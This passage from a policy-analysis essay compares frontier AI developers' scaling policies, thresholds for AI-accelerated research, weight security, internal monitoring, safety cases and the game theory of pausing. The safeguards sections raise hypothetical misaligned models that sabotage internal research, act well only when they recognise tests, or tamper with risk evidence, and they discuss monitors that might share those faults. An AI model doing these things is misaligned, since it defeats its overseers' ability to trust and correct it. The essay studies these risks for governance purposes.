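Davidson allowed exceptions to the speed limit and the compute ratio for a company at risk of falling behind a less cautious rival. The exceptions make both measures easier for a company to accept, but the measures could lapse in the race they are meant to slow.

### Progress from more chips

A company could double its progress just by buying far more chips. Version 2.1 arguably counted this as dramatic acceleration, since its threshold was based on growth in effective compute, whatever the cause. Version 3.4 excludes it, because automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the acceleration. Davidson's threshold excludes growth in training compute altogether.

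Deciding what should count is harder when AI and chips contribute together. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share falls below half once the extra compute for experiments is included. Either estimate is compatible with Version 3.4, since a cause can be substantial without accounting for most of the effect.

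The baseline is a larger problem, because Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without AI's help, which rises as the company buys more chips. Kwa considers a case where compute for research grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go 5.1 times as fast, but AI's contribution would be only just a factor of two. The calculation leaves out that new ideas get harder to find, so the true acceleration would be smaller. Even so, a company's research could go several times faster than before, leaving correspondingly less time to prepare for the other thresholds, without reaching this one.

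Outsiders can't judge such a case without knowing how a company uses its chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it allocates its compute and how much of its AI R&D is done by AI.

### A single discovery

Progress can also jump because people find a much better training method. Neither Anthropic nor Davidson would count that as crossing the threshold, because automation did not cause it. Davidson would still have the company pause if it saw three years of software progress in 18 months, while it worked out whether AI was responsible and whether the pace would last.

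If an AI system made the discovery, automation would clearly be the cause. The definition in version 3.4 would then leave Anthropic to judge whether further acceleration was likely. One lucky find would not make it likely, but a system that can make one major discovery may well make another.

Earlier discoveries can also raise the threshold. Davidson thinks some of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given amount of research. If people produced such a burst and it lasted three model generations, it could become the fastest past pace, which AI-driven progress would then have to double.

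It can even be hard to separate gains from new methods from gains from more chips, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A company that discovered the design early and bought the chips later would see most of the gain when the chips arrived, but would record it as a software improvement. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a few such methods may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Davidson expects the distortion to be small if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

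### Automated engineering without automated ideas

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Under version 3.4 of the policy, automated engineering alone can meet the threshold only if it doubles progress, because the other route requires models to replace the research scientists as well.

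Kwa estimated how much faster coding had already sped up Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, then under a standard economic model their total output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. By Greenblatt's formula, this makes algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. To double the speed of overall progress through code alone, the same researchers would have to produce about 28 times as much code as in 2021–2024.

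The estimate could easily be too high, because AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same result. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for the middle of that range lowers the estimated gain in researchers' output to a factor of about two.

There may also be a limit to how much automated engineering can speed up research. If good ideas were a strict bottleneck, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their output, even if AI wrote all their code instantly. Overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast, and automated engineering could never meet Anthropic's threshold without more compute. Kwa thinks the eightfold rise in code rules out a bottleneck this strict, since researchers would have no use for so much code. A company with such a bottleneck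 could still cross OpenAI's High level, because that level describes giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant.

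## The safeguards a threshold triggers

When a model reaches the research-acceleration threshold, developers protect its weights more heavily, monitor activity inside the company, and argue in writing that the model isn't working against them. They add these safeguards because a filter that stops the public from asking about pathogens does little about a developer's own staff using AI to speed up research, and nothing about a model that sabotages the research it is helping with.

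### Securing the weights

Developers often describe security using five levels that RAND, an American research institute, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
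| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations carrying out routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states carrying out their highest-priority operations |

The steps between levels are large. A typical attack at RAND's SL4 involves about a hundred skilled people working for a year with up to $10 million. At SL5, it involves about a thousand people working for several years with up to $1 billion.

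Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is closest to SL3. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with familiar methods. It doesn't cover attacks by states that single out Anthropic, or by the ten or so private groups with a state's resources. It also excludes any insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, which makes it weaker than SL3 against the company's own staff.

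Anthropic gave two reasons for leaving those insiders out. First, a weapons disaster would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to give them one than a theft by one of a few employees. Second, the main worry in AI research was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. The second reason fits poorly with the rest of the policy, because ASL-3 security was the only fixed standard Anthropic attached to its lower research threshold.

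To meet the standard, Anthropic had to control access to the weights, check the software and hardware it bought, look for intruders, and have independent experts test its defences. It expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. In 2024, it also published plans to require more than one person to approve access to the weights, make that access temporary, and plant fake weights as bait for thieves.

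### Limiting and monitoring use

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard limits what people can get from a model they are allowed to use. It calls for several layers of defence, so that a request that gets past one may fail at the next. In the 2024 plans, classifiers would screen each request, and each answer as the model wrote it. Afterwards, a model that needs little compute would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model, and staff would fix any jailbreak discovered.

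Before a release, Anthropic also had to red-team the system, which means having people attack it to find its weaknesses. The results had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic set no minimum hours or pass mark, because the right standard depends partly on how quickly the company can spot and fix a jailbreak.

Classifiers on a public product don't cover a company's internal tools, which often have fewer restrictions, so developers rely more on monitoring for those tools. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding its monitoring of chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Constantin put the extra compute for this new monitoring at about 20%. Needing that much more compute gives a developer a commercial reason to monitor less,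 which is one argument for writing the requirement down in advance.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misaligned models in more than sixty pages.

Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm without anyone noticing. In case that is wrong, it also says that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that staff have missed. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so its argument depends heavily on the misalignment not being there.

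Anthropic has four kinds of evidence that it isn't: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each alone supports only a verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they justify more confidence, provided they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could weaken more than one kind of evidence, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument.

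### What Anthropic required in 2025

Anthropic set the same requirements for automated research in versions 2.1 and 2.2. When a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to have ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case" about misalignment. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing unintended goals and explain how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The evidence could include tests of the model's abilities, findings about its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.

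If a model could cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, Anthropic needed at least ASL-4 security, which was intended to keep states from stealing the weights. The company thought it might need even stronger security, and it expected to require an affirmative case here too. It had not yet written the ASL-4 standard, so outsiders knew which attackers the standard was meant to stop but not what the company would have to do.

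Anthropic also set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. It could first use a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network or blocking the model's answers on one subject. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also promised not to train models of equal or greater capability until ASL-3 security was in place, and to pause any training run that reached that level. Once the security was ready, training could continue even if the deployment safeguards were not.

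Anthropic came close to having to make an affirmative case in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, because Anthropic had to write the argument about misalignment whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

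Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Version 3.4 still has a similar requirement under its separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic promises there to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its AI systems will not commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

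### The current measures for automated research

For each threshold in version 3.4, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry, because it thinks one company acting alone cannot keep the overall risk low. For automated research, the two lists contain about fifteen measures, which fall into four kinds.

| Kind of measure | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
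|---|---|---|
| Protection | None listed | Defences that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to bypass reliably; security at roughly SL4; internal rules and controls that bind everyone up to the chief executive; compartments, restrictions and code review to limit what AI systems can do |
| Monitoring | Central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for problems | Monitoring of employees; monitoring of AI systems |
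| Argument | Risk Reports, with outside review | Three "strong arguments", covering outsiders, insiders and the models themselves; evidence that models don't tend to deceive or manipulate people |
| Research | "Moonshot" security projects; alignment assessments that draw on interpretability; in-house jailbreak testing that outperforms the public bug bounty | None listed |

Protections and arguments make up nine of the fifteen items, though someone else might divide the lists a little differently. Anthropic lists no protections in its plan for this threshold, but it promises elsewhere in the policy to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

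Under Anthropic's monitoring plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", AI systems would search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or other AI systems, and training that departs from the constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. One weakness is that the AI doing the searching might have the same faults it is looking for.

To make the three strong arguments, a developer would have to show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. It would have to show the same for malicious employees with the highest level of access. It would also have to show that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then AI systems might be doing much of the work behind the risk assessment,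 so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

The research is all in Anthropic's own plan. The moonshot projects explore ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to protect weights from the world's best-resourced attackers, and they count as research because nobody knows whether they will work. Anthropic also described its jailbreak testing as "a research problem", warning in the original goal, which appears in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, that progress might be hard to predict.

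The alignment assessments fall on the border between inspection and research. Examining a finished model is closer to inspection, but Anthropic also wants the assessments to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and to include attempts to defeat its own auditing methods. Testing whether an audit can be fooled produces knowledge that applies to more than one model.

Anthropic's policy does address research directly, and developers need further research to make the arguments it demands. For example, a developer can't provide evidence that a model lacks a tendency to deceive unless somebody has found a reliable way to detect that tendency. For this further research, Anthropic sets a standard of proof but does not say which questions to study.

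Crossing the threshold doesn't start the listed research either. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its plan only summarises promises made elsewhere, mainly in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets a date for each goal. Anthropic set the jailbreak-testing goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 1, 2027, and completed it on October 6, five weeks before declaring the threshold met.

The greatest change since 2025 is in security against states, which Anthropic used to require of itself as a minimum once AI caused a dramatic acceleration. Version 3.4 lists this level of security, SL4, only among its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic's own plan contains research projects that might one day achieve something like it. Those projects could turn out to be more useful than a standard the company had never written down, but completing them would not guarantee that the model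 weights were safe from theft by a state.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic presents its own arguments in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model and any in-house model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, the in-house models covered include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

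Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks of the same two kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It can use the model during those 30 days, which could be a long time if the model speeds up research.

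Each report describes the threats, the evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, and the safeguards in place. Anthropic must then estimate the remaining risk, say whether the benefits justify it, and discuss whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry. This makes the reports more useful than a list of test results, because readers can see where Anthropic falls short of its own advice.

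The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must approve it only if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. In that case, Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

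Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or people's privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can raise concerns if they think too much has been redacted.

Outsiders must review a report if it covers a model that has crossed the research-acceleration threshold and the report is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Trust can request a review at any other time. It approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy within a week of the board receiving the report and have 30 days to publish their comments, including on whether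 the redactions were reasonable.

Reviewers may criticise Anthropic freely, but they cannot publish its confidential information. As a result, the public can see a reviewer's verdict but little of the evidence for it. This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to wait for the review before acting, although the company hopes future reviews will be finished before the board considers a report. Williams and Freund consider the reports valuable for transparency but note that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

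The rule for mandatory review also leaves a gap, because it applies to a model that crosses the threshold, while Anthropic based its November 2026 declaration on the overall pace of progress and on models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic had written a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. Read literally, the rule might therefore not apply to a report that covers only existing models. Anthropic's summary of its plans for automated research promises outside review without mentioning redactions, which suggests it intends something broader.

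### When OpenAI and Google DeepMind would stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the clearest rule for halting development. Under version 2, if a model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model that reaches the lower High level needs security that meets the company's High standard. OpenAI does not require a separate argument about misalignment at the High level, as Anthropic did in 2025, even though a model doing the work of a research engineer would have many chances to tamper with its successors.

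The halting rule is strict about when OpenAI must stop but lets the company decide what is enough to start again. When it paused over Astra's cybersecurity abilities, for example, OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments, extend its monitoring and advance its alignment research. It then confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and presented the stronger safeguards in the same announcement. The pause came early and seems to have been useful, but it was partial, and OpenAI decided how far it went and when it ended. Halting would be harder if a model reached the Critical level for self-improvement, because OpenAI would have to stop the research that was moving fastest.

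In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended security at roughly RAND's SL3 for a model that had substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for one that could automate the work of a whole AI research team. It also asked for a safety case before releasing such a model or using it on a large scale inside the company. The requirement for internal use matters most here because a developer could gain most of the benefit of an automated researcher, and run most of the risk, without releasing it. But the safety case governs the use of a finished model, and Google DeepMind set no rule for halting development as definite as OpenAI's.

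Anthropic's current policy falls between the two. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment at the research-acceleration threshold in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. In the second, every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. If a less careful rival is close behind, the policy allows Anthropic to pause but doesn't require it.

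## Coordination between competing developers

Anthropic makes its promises to delay depend on what its competitors do because it doubts that a company stopping alone would make the world safer. The people who designed responsible scaling policies saw this problem in 2023 and hoped to ease it by having developers publicly announce in advance what would make them stop.

A developer that pauses alone to build safeguards loses ground to rivals that carry on. Anthropic argues in its current policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, thinks the delay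 probably used up much of a lead of several months. Investors don't always punish caution, though. Anthropic's shares rose in November when it delayed another model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Rivals can learn when a developer would pause from a published condition, but not from a general promise to be careful. Companies can also use published conditions to coordinate without a private agreement. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft its first policy, thought that competition law prevented American developers from making such an agreement, though he is not a lawyer. But a condition only works as a signal if people can tell when a model has met it. Anthropic found that it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act because it was unsure whether models had crossed its thresholds.

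If several developers adopt similar conditions for stopping, they can do so at about the same time, and none of them falls far behind. Governments can also turn the shared conditions into law. Hubinger thought governments were good at dealing with a few companies that ignore a standard that most of their industry has accepted.

### A two-developer example

Suppose developers A and B are both about to cross a dangerous threshold, and each can pause or race. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the developer.

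| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by making the same choice it expects B to make. If B pauses, pausing gets A 4 instead of 3, and if B races, racing gets A 2 instead of 1. Both would rather pause together than race together, but they may still race because neither trusts the other. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. With these numbers, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause.

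A credible conditional promise solves the problem. Suppose A promises to pause if B does. B now gets 4 by pausing and 2 by racing, so B pauses. A then has no reason to break its promise, because it would get 3 by racing and gets 4 by pausing.

More competitors make trust harder. If A has four rivals that decide independently, and a pause fails if even one of them keeps racing, each rival has to be about 84% likely to pause before A should risk pausing.

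Suppose the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to automate its research would gain a lasting lead. Racing is then better for A whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 4 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone can't solve it. A can promise to pause if B does, but B doesn't pause because it knows that A would then gain by breaking its word.

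A regulator could change the outcome by penalizing any company that raced. With a penalty of 1.5, a company that raced alone would get 3.5, less than the 4 it would get by pausing as well. If the other company raced, joining it would bring 0.5, less than the 1 from pausing alone. Any penalty above 1 makes pausing the better choice in both cases.

Companies might also keep their promises if they expected to face the same choice repeatedly. A company that broke a promise would gain 1 immediately, but if its rival never trusted it again, it would lose 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, the threat of losing that trust is enough to deter a company from breaking its promise if there is always at least a one in three chance of another round. AI that speeds up research makes this deterrent less reliable, because the company that races first might get so far ahead that there is no next round.

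### The debate in 2023

Hubinger presented responsible scaling policies as the most effective way he knew to bring about a pause. He thought many calls for a pause lacked a concrete policy and did not say what would end the pause, whereas a good scaling policy would state when a developer must stop and when it may resume. He also expected companies to accept strict limits on future models more readily than limits on the models they were already selling.

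In his plan, companies would adopt such policies voluntarily, and governments would then make them compulsory. By the time models might be able to seize control, researchers would need ways to check that they understood a model well enough to rule out hidden dangers. If interpretability had not advanced that far, developers would have to stop scaling and move resources into it. The plan specifies a field of research and gives companies a reason to fund it, but it works only if they follow the stopping rule. Critics replied that a company deciding for itself when to resume would face the same competitive pressure that had made it reluctant to stop.

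Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the original design, saw the policies mainly as a route to regulation. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argued that voluntary promises could not replace laws, because some developers would not make them and nobody would oversee them adequately. He supported the policies because he thought they would give regulators existing practices to build on and give the public something specific to criticise. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

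Christiano estimated that very good policies could cut the risk roughly tenfold. When a reader objected that this seemed far too optimistic, he said he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI. He also accepted that the word "responsible" might mislead people, since even a tenfold reduction could leave a 1% risk of extinction.

Holden Karnofsky saw the policies as a compromise. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his. But some people thought the dangers were far-fetched, some expected safety work to keep up, and some cared more about the United States staying ahead. He thought all of them could accept a pause under certain conditions, and that agreeing on some conditions would not prevent anyone from proposing more later. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest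 in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Karnofsky was unsure about partial pauses because badly enforced rules might depend on companies complying voluntarily. The people most worried about AI would then leave the field while the least worried raced ahead. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it rewrote its policy in 2026, an effort he led.

Siméon Campos, who worked on AI safety standards, thought responsible scaling policies were poor risk management with a reassuring name. He compared them with the general standards used in other industries, under which an organisation defines how much risk it will accept and searches systematically for ways things could go wrong. In his view, the scaling policies did neither, and governments that copied them might lock in a weak framework.

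Campos objected most strongly to what he called the white knight clause, which allowed a company to loosen its restrictions if a more dangerous competitor was pulling ahead. He argued that every company could use this exception because every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones. Such a clause is hard to avoid because, as the example above shows, a promise to pause only if others do needs some exception for a rival that races. But if each company decides for itself whether its rivals are racing, a company that simply wants to continue can use the exception as an excuse.

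Campos also doubted that early policies would become more ambitious. Karnofsky replied that companies often revise their own policies faster than industries revise their standards. He was right about the speed, but Anthropic's policy on stopping development has become less ambitious, as Campos feared. Christiano's expectation that these policies would shape regulation has partly come true. Laws now draw on them, but mostly require companies to be open about their plans.

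### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic made this commitment unilaterally, and the limit was absolute because it applied to the risk from Anthropic's own models, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 ended the commitment in February 2026.

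The old commitment had exceptions from the start. Williams and Freund point out that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version broadened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also have to press the US government to act.

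The rewrite therefore changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards for future models and promises to strengthen them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. Without evidence about what its rivals are doing, Anthropic is no longer committed to the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's main reason was the disadvantage of pausing alone, which it called a collective-action problem. It also cited unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. For example, RAND had judged that SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easier standards for its higher safety levels, but it thought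 this would defeat their purpose.

According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing those consequences should make the company more honest about what its models can do. It also removes much of the reason for having a threshold, which was to make the developer adopt such safeguards or pause when the danger became serious.

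The collective-action argument is strongest if AI development resembles the second version of the example, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If it resembles the first, a company that gives up its promise to pause can help cause the race it fears. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen when it changed its policy. Because the change was a precaution, nobody found out whether a pause at the old thresholds would have persuaded other companies to follow. Williams and Freund think such a pause could have been a credible warning that spurred others to act.

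### Marginal risk

Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models' marginal risk is low. Suppose that any one of three companies' models would create a 10% chance of catastrophe on its own. Because an attacker needs only one good model, a second adds just one percentage point and a third adds another, for a total of 12%. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only one point, but if all three withdrew, the risk would fall by twelve points.

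Marginal risk is a reasonable guide to what one company can achieve alone, but it works poorly for deciding what the industry should do. Anthropic partly accounts for this in its policy by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. When it relies on marginal risk in a dangerous environment, it must also explain the benefits of continuing, including any for safety research.

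The argument that competitors pose the same risk works better for misuse than for misalignment. An attacker who can't get help from one model may turn to another. But if a misaligned model sabotages research inside Anthropic, a rival's model doing the same elsewhere does not reduce the danger. A company that uses AI to automate its research should therefore find it harder to excuse the risk by pointing to its competitors.

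### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research-acceleration threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
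| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

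The first two promises cover cases where waiting has relatively little downside. In the first, nobody is close enough to overtake Anthropic soon, and in the second, the competitors already have their risks under control. Neither covers the most dangerous case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them can't show that its models are safe.

Suppose that two companies had both adopted Appendix A, were level with each other, and could not yet make a strong argument for safety. Neither would have to delay, because neither would have a clear lead or a rival that had contained its risks. The promise could still help if one company stopped before building a highly capable model and could prove it, because the other would then be in the lead and would have to delay. But the company that stops first risks getting the lone pauser's payoff of 1.

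A promise that began "we will pause if you do" would come closer to solving the problem in the first example. But each company would have to check that the other had stopped, which is difficult when much of the research is private. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its situations applies and will have to use its judgement. The words "every competitor" make this harder, because one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise.

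Anthropic's freedom to pause in other cases gives rivals little to rely on.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published by OpenAI in April 2025, also says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

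Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it. The clause is another version of Campos's white knight clause, since it lets one company's carelessness weaken another's safeguards. But its conditions offer some protection. OpenAI can lower its standards only after a rival has released a system, whereas Anthropic's promises can lapse because a rival is expected to develop one. OpenAI must also announce that it is doing so, which would warn the public and might embarrass both companies.

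The test of overall risk is the weakest of these conditions because it allows the marginal-risk argument that once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one may add little risk. OpenAI could satisfy the test even if the combined risk from both systems was unacceptable.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its 2025 framework, writing that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole field applies them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore kept the option of responding to careless rivals. Only Anthropic also promises to delay when it has a clear lead, but OpenAI's clause is stricter by default because its safeguards remain in force until the company decides to change them.

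By September 2026, OpenAI was calling for complementary national and international standards, with common ways of measuring AI and reporting incidents, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Under the present policies, two companies can describe a threshold in similar words and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Common measurements would help with this basic weakness.

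### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, made nine complaints against Anthropic, which are reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One was that version 3.0 of the company's responsible scaling policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded that Anthropic could be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough.

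Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research organisation GovAI but wrote in their own names, also disliked the rewrite at first. They accept that Anthropic let people believe its promise to pause was binding, despite the exception in the footnote, and that some people have lost trust in its commitments as a result. But they came to see the rewrite as the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it thought it would then lose its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but this would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Instead, it openly dropped the promise and published more about its risks.

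Williams and Freund are right that a promise a company does not intend to keep is worse than none, because it falsely reassures the public. But this is mainly a reason to be honest about the change, and it does not show that Anthropic had to give up so much. Williams and Freund themselves suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

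The loss of trust also makes coordination harder. In the first example, a developer should pause only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, and a company that has withdrawn one promise will find it harder to convince rivals that it will keep the next. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may publish a change on the day it takes effect, so a competitor that had paused because of one of Anthropic's promises might get no warning that the promise was about to end. A fixed notice period would make the promises more useful to rivals.

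### The race to the top

Anthropic has another theory of how one company can influence the rest, which it calls a race to the top. It hopes that visible safety measures will give other companies a reason to improve their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them. He stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

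His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He finds that other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and the media can sometimes have a similar effect.

This lowers the payoff from racing. If careless companies lose enough staff and customers, the lone racer's payoff might fall from 5 back to 3, and a conditional promise could work again. No company has to trust another for this to happen, since each improves its safeguards to compete for staff and customers.

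Some evidence suggests that one developer's safety policies can lead others to adopt similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies have since introduced similar classifiers to block help with biological weapons. But the companies could still build and sell more capable models under these measures. A long pause would cost them far more, and a better reputation among job candidates might not make up for it.

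Amodei admits that while a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A leader's influence can also lower standards. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will copy Anthropic in weakening their commitments but not in publishing Risk Reports and safety goals.

### What the laws took from the policies

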